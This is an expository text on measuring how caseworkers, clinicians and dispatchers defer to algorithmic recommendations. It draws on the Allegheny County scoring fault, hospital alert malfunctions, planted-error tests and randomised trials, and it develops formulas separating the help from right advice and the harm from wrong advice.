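A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what experienced staff do with wrong scores. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

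The fault caused some of the database queries that supplied the model to wrongly return zeros, so some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been and found that most of the original scores were right or nearly right. They then compared the workers' decisions with both versions of the score, using 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out some reports, including those that the law required the county to investigate, where workers had no choice.

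The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but afterwards a larger share of investigations went to cases with high recalculated scores. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory mark, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers did not follow wrong scores blindly, however. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all cases that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were less successful with scores that were too high, because below the top of the scale they investigated those cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

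Investigators' later decisions suggest the workers' judgement was good. In the same 11 to 15 band, they offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

These figures show that workers used other information, but not that they noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases, because those families had more worrying records. The data also can't show how many of the wrongly marked cases workers would have investigated without the mark. With hidden cases, the county could have estimated both.

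The workers' overrides do not seem to have exposed the fault either. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records. These workers were also well placed to notice errors, because they heard the call themselves, could look up the correct records in another system, and had learned the job before the score existed. Staff who have only worked with a score might do worse.

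### Firing rates and written complaints

An organisation can look for faults without waiting for outcomes or overrides by tracking how often its system makes each recommendation, which for a hospital alert is the firing rate. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. To estimate the effect of each fault, they predicted the normal number of alerts from the date and whether it was a weekday, then compared this with the actual number.

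| Alert | Cause of the fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | Another system changed the drug's code | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing over 850 days |
| Many alerts at once | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart patients | A drug-classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days |

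Users reported the last two faults almost immediately. After the upgrade, for example, the software suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The faults that stopped alerts from firing lasted much longer, because nobody can override or complain about an alert that never appears. The drug code changed in November 2009, and the hospital found out in February 2013 only because the alert failed to fire when Wright happened to demonstrate it. His team then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and noticed the gap in the lead-test alerts.

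Such faults may be common. Of 29 hospital information chiefs who answered a survey, 27 reported experiencing at least one malfunction. Those who had experienced one may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportion could be lower.

In the benefits office, the equivalent of a firing rate is the share of claims the model would refuse, normally 34%. If the model's accuracy fell to 70% on entitled and unentitled claimants alike, that share would rise to 42%, and the office would notice without asking staff anything. But if accuracy fell to 70% because the model wrongly refused 170 claims in every 1,000 and wrongly paid 130, the share would stay at 34%. Disagreement in hidden cases would rise to 38% in both situations.

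The reasons people write when they override an alert can also help to locate a fault. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) examined the 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group that had each attracted at least ten written comments. They read up to 50 comments for each rule and checked them against patients' records. They classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement, which together made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use. A single alert that contradicted a rule's own logic was enough to class the rule as broken, so many of the 62 may have worked properly most of the time.

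The comments were often specific. One alert warned of low potassium in patients who had normal results, because the laboratory had stored a word such as "hemolyzed" where the software expected a number. Correcting the rule cut the number of alerts from 977 a week to 474. One doctor wrote "He is on beta blocker!" in response to another alert, which recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software filed it under a different class.

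Aaron and colleagues also tested ways of deciding which rules to check first. A random order would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking rules by how often doctors commented did no better than that, finding 8. Ranking them by the share of comments with angry words or punctuation found 16. A classifier trained on labelled comments found 17, which hardly justified the extra work. The hospital group now sends a daily email of all new comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

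This depends on people writing something useful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides. They typed a comment for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68% of those comments were meaningless, such as a single letter repeated. A benefits office that made every caseworker type a reason might get many such entries, so it might work better to make the box optional and let caseworkers see that someone reads their replies.

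### Whether departures from the model carry information

Overrides can warn of a fault only if staff are more likely to override wrong recommendations than right ones. The office audits paid claims, so it can test this on claims that staff paid against the model's recommendation. When the model recommends refusal, 21% of claimants are entitled. If staff overrode right and wrong refusals at the same rate, 21% of the claimants they paid would also be entitled. The actual figure is 51%, so overrides add a good deal of information to the model's recommendation.

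Staff can also depart from a score because it doesn't measure exactly what they want to achieve. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a child-protection score in a US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance of a child entering foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions.

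Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though Grimon and Mills put the reduction at 29% in an earlier version, so the exact size is uncertain. Yet the teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores. A manager who judged the tool by how closely decisions followed it would have concluded that it had no effect.

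Grimon and Mills think the score helped the teams use other information. The teams' notes suggest that they talked more about family structure and what had changed since earlier reports when they had the score, perhaps because they spent less effort piecing together the family's history. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but a team has to decide whether another investigation would help. A family that the county already knows well might have a high score but gain little from another visit.

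The researchers also estimated that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This evidence is weaker because, as in the benefits office, the algorithm never decided alone. The teams also had advantages that many offices lack, including information the algorithm didn't have and time to discuss each case.

In a second trial, decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors had the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. Some of that fall could be because children were no longer living at home. Both trials still found benefits, although decisions moved closer to the score only in the second.

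## Telling habitual deference from justified trust

A recommendation can move a caseworker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Her agreement with the model rises either way, so the benefits office needs to measure the two effects separately.

- ***B*** is how much showing the recommendation raises agreement when the model is right.
- ***H*** is how much showing it raises agreement when the model is wrong.

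In the constructed example, *B* is 10 percentage points (agreement rises from 80% to 90%) and *H* is 40 percentage points (agreement rises from 20% to 60%).

### How the two effects combine

Let *m* be the share of claims on which the model is right. The office has only two options, to pay or refuse, so a caseworker who agrees with a right recommendation is correct and one who agrees with a wrong recommendation is mistaken. Each extra agreement of the first kind therefore adds a correct decision, and each extra agreement of the second kind removes one. Weighting each effect by how often it can occur gives:

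change in accuracy = *mB* − (1 − *m*)*H*

| Model's accuracy (*m*) | Gain from right recommendations | Loss from wrong ones | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 points | 4 points | +5 points |
| 0.8 | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 points | 12 points | −5 points |

The break-even accuracy is *H* / (*B* + *H*), which is 0.8 here.

Staff respond to recommendations in the same way in all three rows. When the model is right on 90% of claims, a manager who looks only at average accuracy sees a gain of five points and has no reason to worry about deference. Wrong recommendations already spoil 400 decisions a month, but right ones improve 900. If the model's accuracy falls to 70% and staff respond in the same way, the office makes 500 more mistakes a month than it would without the model.

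The formula doesn't apply directly to decisions with three or more options. Someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may still choose another wrong answer, and someone who follows a wrong recommendation may otherwise have made a different mistake.

A holdout can show how much of the extra agreement is with right recommendations and how much is with wrong ones. Overall agreement rises by *mB* + (1 − *m*)*H*, which is 13 points in the example, and accuracy rises by *mB* − (1 − *m*)*H*, which is 5. Half the sum of these figures, 9 points, is the extra agreement with right recommendations, and half the difference, 4 points, is the extra agreement with wrong ones. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 points without a measurable change in errors, so the same calculation divides the extra agreement about evenly, with a wide margin of error.

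The four points are the product (1 − *m*)*H*, and the office can't separate the two factors without knowing *m*. Wrong recommendations might be rare and very persuasive, or common and less persuasive.

### When it is reasonable to follow a wrong recommendation

A high *H* doesn't prove that people follow the model out of habit. If the office's staff followed every recommendation, *H* would be 80 points, the highest possible value in this example, but they would also be right on 90% of claims, compared with 85% now. A caseworker who knows nothing the model doesn't know may be wise to follow it, even though she will sometimes make a mistake by doing so.

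A better test is whether, among claims where staff would have disagreed with the model on their own, they give way more often when the model is right. In the example, staff give way half the time whether the recommendation is right (disagreement falls from 20% to 10%) or wrong (it falls from 80% to 40%), which is the pattern habitual deference would produce.

Suppose staff instead gave way on 70% of these claims when the model was right and 20% when it was wrong. *B* would be 14 points, *H* would be 16, and staff would be right on 91% of claims, slightly more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy then fell to 70%, its advice would still raise staff accuracy by five points. These staff trust the model but also notice signs that it is wrong.

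People can be blamed for missing such signs only if the signs exist. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that the term "automation bias" applies only when people have access to evidence against the recommendation. They distinguish a weak form, in which people don't consult that evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the system anyway. They also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload.

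*H* includes all of these, along with mistakes nobody could have noticed. The office could separate them by logging which documents caseworkers open before they decide. If a caseworker never opened the payslip that contradicted the model, she may need more time or a better screen. If she opened it and still followed the model, the office should find out why.

Asking staff why they changed a decision can also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the classification, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A changed classification can come from looking at the image again, while a change in confidence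 alone may be mere reassurance. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are weaker evidence than a comparison of decisions.

### Ignoring, complying and defying

McLaughlin and Spiess classify responses to advice by what someone would do on the same case under each possible recommendation, and with no recommendation. In the benefits office, their four classes would look like this.

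| Class | What the caseworker would do on the claim |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Make the same decision whatever the model recommends |
| Comply | Pay if the model recommends payment and refuse if it recommends refusal |
| Defy | Do the opposite of whatever the model recommends |
| Change | Make one decision with no recommendation, and the opposite one if she sees any recommendation |

The class describes one caseworker's response to one claim, so the same person might comply on a claim with complicated earnings and ignore the model on a simple one. Nobody can observe the class directly, because the caseworker sees only one version of the screen for each claim.

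McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the action it recommends. This rules out defying and changing. Agreement can then rise only on claims where the caseworker complies and would otherwise have decided differently. *B* is the share of such claims among those the model gets right, and *H* is the share among those it gets wrong. If some people do defy the model, both figures are net effects. An *H* of 40 points could mean that wrong recommendations push staff towards the recommended action on 45% of claims and away from it on 5%.

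They also ran an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to make the right decision 76% of the time. The participants knew that all the applicants for engineering jobs were good.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from the recommendation |
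|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| The algorithm's best decision on its own | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Designed for the sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The third group departed from the recommendations more often than the second and made better decisions. Its algorithm ignored engineering applicants when choosing what to recommend, on the assumption that people would recognise them as good without help. Participants often correctly overrode it for those applicants. They had been told exactly how the algorithm worked and what information it lacked, whereas few caseworkers are told this.

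McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish a decision made without a recommendation on a particular case from one made where no algorithm exists. Cases with hidden recommendations provide evidence only about the first, because staff may have learned from the model's recommendations on other cases. *B* and *H* therefore measure the effect of displaying a recommendation, not the effect of introducing the model.

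### When disagreeing feels risky

A caseworker may notice that a recommendation is wrong and still follow it, because she fears the consequences of overriding it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the recommendation as a default, so that a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if she made it against the algorithm's advice.

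Suppose a caseworker considers a wrong payment and a wrong refusal equally bad. Without advice, she pays if she thinks there is at most a 50% chance that the claimant is not entitled. Now suppose the model recommends refusal, and she expects so much blame for ignoring it that a wrong payment would cost her three times as much as before. She will now pay only if she puts that chance at 25% or less. The general rule, after a recommendation to refuse, is to pay if:

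chance of non-entitlement ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *Δ*)

Here *c*₁ is the cost of a wrong refusal, *c*₂ is the cost of a wrong payment, and *Δ* is the extra cost of making a wrong payment against advice. In the example, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and *Δ* is 2. If the caseworker has weighed all the evidence, including the recommendation, and concludes that there is a 40% chance that the claimant is not entitled, she will refuse the claim even though she thinks the claimant is probably entitled.

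McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons *Δ* might exist. Departing from advice can attract audits, complaints or lawsuits, much as Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble from supervisors. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and may count doing worse than the recommendation would have as a loss. In the model, a larger *Δ* never reduces adherence and never improves decisions. It can even make advice worse than having no advice, because decision-makers stop using what they know.

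The added risk of blame for going against advice is probably not the same in both directions. A wrong payment against advice can turn up in an audit, while a wrong refusal may never come to light. The office could therefore calculate *H* separately for wrong recommendations to refuse and wrong recommendations to pay. If *H* were 60 points for wrong refusal recommendations and 20 for wrong payment recommendations, fear of blame would be a more plausible explanation than simple inattention. Inattention can also be uneven, so the office would still need to ask staff about it.

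McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding the recommendation when the algorithm is least certain. This can improve decisions, but it can't replace a randomised holdout, because the claims the algorithm is least certain about differ from the rest. An office that did both would need to log why each recommendation was withheld.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

To estimate *H*, the office has to know which recommendations were wrong in both hidden and shown cases. It could get this information from three sources.

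| Source | How the office learns the right answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | It audits the claims that staff paid | Refused claims remain unknown |
| Second readings | An investigator decides the claim afresh | Expensive, and distorted by the investigator's own mistakes |
| Planted errors | It chose the wrong recommendation itself | They may not resemble the model's real errors |

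Later outcomes are enough on their own only when the correct answer becomes known whatever the decision. In the benefits office, audits show that wrong recommendations lead to 12 more wrong payments and 28 fewer correct payments per 1,000 claims, which together make up the four percentage points calculated earlier. The audits don't show the total number of wrong recommendations, because some of those claims were refused.

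A random sample of full investigations would fill this gap. If the office investigated 500 claims and found that 50 recommendations were wrong, it would estimate the model's error rate at 10%. Dividing four points by 10% gives an *H* of 40 points. Chance variation in the sample alone would give *H* a range of about 32 to 54 points, and uncertainty about the four points would widen that range.

The investigators shouldn't see the recommendation or the first decision, since they might defer to either. They also need to be considerably more accurate than the caseworkers. Suppose the office used ordinary second readers who were right 80% of the time. Of every 260 recommendations they called wrong, only 80 would be wrong and the other 180 would be right. *H* would then appear to be about 19 points instead of 40, so the office would greatly underestimate its staff's deference.

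### Planting errors

The office can avoid this problem by inserting recommendations that it knows are wrong. A planted-error test might work as follows.

1. **Choose the claims.** The office takes closed claims that it has fully investigated and changes the names and dates, so that no real claimant is waiting for the decision.
2. **Assign the recommendations.** Software randomly gives each claim a wrong recommendation, a right one or none.
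3. **Insert the claims at random times.** Sixty among 10,000 a month would be too few to change the model's apparent accuracy much.
4. **Record the response.** The log stores the decision, the time taken and the documents opened.
5. **Correct it immediately.** As soon as the caseworker submits her decision, the software cancels it before a payment or letter goes out. It tells her that the claim was a test and shows her the evidence for the right answer.

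*H* is the share of staff who follow the wrong recommendation minus the share who reach the same wrong answer without one. *B* is the same difference for claims with right recommendations. A test with no unaided group can't measure either effect on its own.

Correcting a planted error immediately prevents a caseworker from learning a false rule and applying it to real claims, but it also reveals that the office is testing her. Her response to the first planted error is therefore the best guide to her ordinary behaviour, provided that colleagues haven't warned her. Her later responses show how she works when she expects a test. Whether the office may deceive its staff also depends on ethics and employment law.

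Airport security has used a similar method for many years. Software known as threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial, whether she spotted it or missed it. Its use shows that an organisation can test staff and give them feedback during live work. But the software tests whether people find a rare object in an image, not whether they reject wrong advice. Screeners also know that it is running.

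If caseworkers know about a planted-error test, it can't show how they would behave without one. They will probably check more carefully, so the measured *H* may be too low. They may also become suspicious of correct recommendations. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations they follow falls from 60% to 40%, and the share of correct ones they follow falls from 90% to 85%. They catch more of the model's mistakes, but their overall accuracy falls from 85% to 82.5%. A manager who counted only the planted errors they caught would think the test had improved their work.

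Even a secret test measures only how caseworkers respond to the kind of error the office planted. A recommendation to refuse someone who is obviously entitled is easier to reject than one based on a slightly wrong income figure. If the test uses closed claims, the caseworker also can't phone the claimant, which might be how she would normally discover a mistake. The best planted errors therefore copy errors the model has actually made, in claims where the file contains evidence that contradicts them.

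Another method is to ask the caseworker for a provisional decision, then show the recommendation and let the caseworker revise it. This records both decisions on the same claim. However, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Asking for a decision first may therefore reduce deference, but it would underestimate *H* in an office that normally shows the recommendation from the start.

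### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have run many experiments with deliberately wrong advice, but few isolate *H*, partly because of how they count errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted any match with the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By this rule, the benefits office would have a bias rate of 60%, although staff would have made a third of those mistakes without any advice.

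Another common design compares people who receive right advice with people who receive wrong advice. If the two sets of cases are equally hard, the gap in accuracy is *B* + *H*. In the benefits office, the gap would be 50 points (90% against 40%), of which 10 are help lost by not receiving right advice and 40 are harm from wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) used this comparison in a mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggestions that the researchers had invented but that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

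| Experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A second review, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, specifies that the figures of about 80% are for correct advice. The 60-point fall among inexperienced readers therefore reflects both the loss of help from correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. It is still strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead specialists, since even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the advice was wrong. The size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, where real errors don't follow ten correct suggestions in a row.

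Newer trials use advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the rest could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning.

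The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Scores fell even though the advice was optional and only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

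The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap could come from good advice helping one group rather than flawed advice misleading the other. A physician who ignored the flawed advice and reasoned as well as she could alone might still score below a colleague who received good advice.

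*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians seem to have used the warning signs, but the overall score doesn't show whether they rejected more wrong advice or used right advice better. The traffic light also gave them new information as well as a reason to be careful.

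An experiment on brain scans comes closer to measuring *H*, because the same people read the images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 scans twice. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Their agreement with the false alarm therefore rose by 40 percentage points, the same *H* as in the benefits office. Agreement rose by 13 points among moderately experienced readers and did not rise among very experienced ones. These figures are rough because there were only nine readers, and a reader who moved just one step up the scale, to slight suspicion, counted as agreeing.

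Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional, unautomated checklist.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience protects people from over-relying on automation. Experience gave partial protection in the mammography study and apparently full protection in the small aneurysm study. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite later research in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation hadn't flagged. The benefits office should therefore measure over-reliance among its senior caseworkers instead of assuming they are immune.

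*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows how average accuracy can hide the influence of advice. In the study, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. This shift was larger when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without receiving a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those working alone.

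The participants were online volunteers solving word puzzles, so the effect sizes may not apply to caseworkers. But the result fits the formula, in which help and harm can cancel out. An office where this happened could see no average effect and wrongly conclude that its staff were ignoring the model.

### When people make little use of good advice

Staff sometimes make little use of a model. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. Whenever the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The system also logged the suppressed alerts, which makes them silent recommendations.

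In the trial, Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls, then checked them against the Danish register of cardiac arrests and analysed the 654 that met their criteria and involved a confirmed arrest. The alert was right in all of these, so the comparison measures *B*. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. *B* was 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance (reported *p* = 0.15).

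The alerts didn't save time either. They appeared after an average of 1.39 minutes, but dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. If they had acted on every correct alert, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests and responded to the rest about 20 seconds sooner.

Blomberg and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of arrests recognised, but unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5%, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% range for *B* of about −2 to +7 points, so the trial can't exclude a useful effect.

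Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, since 82% of the alerts they saw were false alarms. If all errors were equally bad, an *H* of 0.6 points would cancel a *B* of 2.6, because false alarms were much more common than correct alerts. But missing a cardiac arrest is worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. If it were 50 times as bad, the alerts would be worthwhile as long as *H* stayed below about 28 points.

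Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from their main comparison, so it doesn't measure *H*. Their logs could be used to estimate it, because the system displayed 2,122 false alerts and suppressed another 2,161. They report that about 65% of these calls received a full cardiac-arrest response, but they don't give separate figures for the two groups. Comparing those figures would show whether seeing false alerts led dispatchers to send unnecessary help.

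They suggest examining whether more training could persuade dispatchers to follow the alerts. Training that only encouraged obedience would probably raise *H* along with *B*. Reducing false alarms would make the alerts more worth following, but the developers would have to avoid missing more arrests.

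## How behaviour changes with repeated use of the model

Besides learning from past recommendations, a caseworker who uses the model every day may get out of the habit of checking payslips herself. Her decisions on claims where the recommendation is hidden therefore show how a regular user works without it, not how she would work in an office that had never had a model.

The constructed example has so far assumed that staff are right on 80% of claims without the model, whether it is hidden for that claim or they have never used it. Suppose instead that the benefits office never gave the model to some randomly chosen caseworkers, and that a year after launch they are right on 83% of claims. The 80% in hidden claims would then reflect a loss of skill among the caseworkers who use the model. The holdout would still show a gain of five percentage points, from 80% to 85%, but the gain over never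 having had the model would be only two points.

If managers switched the display off, staff would probably make about 500 more mistakes a month, at least until they got back into practice. The two-point gain, or 200 fewer mistakes a month, is a better guide to what another office would gain by adopting the model.

### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these questions. Each is a difference between two groups of decision-makers on the same date who differ in how much they have used the algorithm. In the benefits office, the groups might look like this a year after launch.

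| Past use of the model | This month | Correct decisions | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Hidden | 83% | 76% |
| Never | Shown for the first time | 87% | 83% |
| On every claim | Shown | 85% | 87% |
| On every claim | Hidden for the first time | 80% | 74% |

- **Global effect.** This compares people who have always had the model with people who have never had it: 85 − 83 = +2 points.
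- **Immediate effect.** This compares people seeing the model for the first time with people who have never had it: 87 − 83 = +4 points.
- **Habituation effect.** This compares long-standing users with first-time users: 85 − 87 = −2 points.
- **Skilling effect.** This compares long-standing users who have just lost the model with people who have never had it: 80 − 83 = −3 points.

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the accuracy of first-time users cancels out: (87 − 83) + (85 − 87) = 85 − 83. If staff see the recommendation on nearly every claim, the gap between shown and hidden claims is roughly the global effect minus the skilling effect. Here that is 2 − (−3) = 5, the five-point gap in the holdout.

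All the comparisons have to use the same date, because the value of advice can change for reasons other than habit. Suppose the model improved accuracy by six points in its first week, when nobody was used to it, and the global effect is now two points. If first-time users today gain four points, then two of the four lost points come from changed circumstances, such as a different mix of claims, and the other two come from habituation.

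### What opposite signs mean

If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect is negative, advice helps at first and then helps less. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that people may come to follow the algorithm whatever it recommends, or may tire of it and ignore it even when it is right. They recommend interviewing decision-makers to find out which has happened.

The office could also compare how often each group agrees with the model. In the example, long-standing users agree more often than first-time users (87% against 83%), so they aren't ignoring it. If the office also knew which recommendations were wrong, it would see that habitual deference grows with use. Both groups follow about 90% of the right recommendations, but long-standing users follow 60% of the wrong ones, compared with 30% for first-time users. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing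 recommendations only on the cases where they are most likely to help.

A negative immediate effect with a positive habituation effect suggests that people need time to learn to use the tool. A short trial with new users could therefore lead an organisation to reject a tool that would have become useful. Staff could practise on closed claims before using the tool on open ones, and a simpler screen might shorten the learning period.

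A positive habituation effect doesn't prove that people have learned to use advice carefully. Staff in the benefits office would also become more accurate if they followed every recommendation without thinking, but they would then repeat the model's mistakes if it failed.

The skilling effect is negative if people have become worse at deciding alone, which researchers call deskilling, and positive if they have learned something they can use without the algorithm. Deskilling matters even in an office that never plans to switch its model off, because a caseworker who can no longer assess a claim herself will struggle to notice when the model is wrong.

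### The double-wedge design

A holdout randomised by case can't separate the four effects, because every decision-maker in it has worked on some cases with the algorithm's output shown and others with it hidden. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning each decision-maker to one of four schedules: always having the algorithm, never having it, starting on a staggered date, or stopping on a staggered date. They call this design a stepped double wedge because a stepped-wedge trial has only the staggered starts.

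They also derive a formula for the group sizes that minimise the worst-case error. For 40 caseworkers over five months, it gives roughly these numbers.

| Schedule | Caseworkers |
|---|---|
| Never have the model | 6 |
| Always have the model | 5 |
| Start in month 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 4, 4, 4 and 5 |
| Stop in month 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 3 in each month |

In month 4, eight caseworkers have had the model continuously, including three who will lose it in month 5 and five who always have it. Another eleven have never had it, including five who will start in month 5 and six who never will. Four more start using it in month 4, and three stop that month. The office would then use these groups to estimate the effects.

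| Effect | Comparison in month 4 |
|---|---|
| Global | 8 continuous users against 11 who have never had the model |
| Immediate | 4 new starters against 11 who have never had the model |
| Habituation | 8 continuous users against 4 new starters |
| Skilling | 3 who have just stopped against 11 who have never had the model |

The remaining 14 caseworkers started or stopped in an earlier month, and their month 4 decisions aren't used in any of these comparisons. The groups also shrink over time. The office can use 33 of its 40 caseworkers to estimate the global effect in month 2, but only 11 by month 5.

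The estimates are unbiased if caseworkers don't influence one another, don't change their behaviour in anticipation of a later switch, and affect claimants only through their decisions. A caseworker who knows she will lose the model next month might start practising without it now, so the office should keep the schedule secret until each change takes effect.

The design is harder to run in this office because Wang and Baiocchi assume one decision per person in each period, whereas a caseworker here decides about 250 claims a month and soon stops being a first-time user. The office would have to estimate the immediate effect from her first few days with the model. It would also have to set up the groups before launch, because afterwards no existing caseworker would be new to the model. It could randomise new recruits instead, but beginners may respond to the model's advice differently from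 experienced staff.

Only 51 of the 274 trials (18.6%) in Wang and Baiocchi's review tried to measure how the effect of assistance changed with exposure or whether it lasted after the assistance ended. Every trial had at least one person who used the algorithm more than once, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. The count of 51 is approximate because Wang had to correct the AI tool's answer for 36 trials, changing some from yes to no and others from no to yes.

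### How habit biases a holdout randomised by case

When an organisation randomises by case, habit can distort even a simple estimate of the global effect. People in the experiment see the recommendation on only some of their cases, so they form weaker habits than they would if they saw it every time.

Wang and Baiocchi work this out for a simple model of growing deference. Each time a person sees a recommendation, she becomes a little more likely to agree with the next one she sees. Three quantities matter:

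- *p* is the share of cases in which the recommendation is shown.
- *m* is the share of recommendations that are right.
- *b* is the strength of carry-over, meaning how much agreement in shown cases would eventually rise if people saw the recommendation every time.

If people see the recommendation on a share *p* of cases, the habit reaches only *p* × *b* in the long run. Agreement in shown cases therefore falls short of its full level by (1 − *p*) × *b*. Of the missing agreements, a share *m* would have been with right recommendations and a share 1 − *m* with wrong ones, so each is worth *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1 correct decisions on average. Multiplying the two gives the long-run bias:

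bias = −(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)*b*

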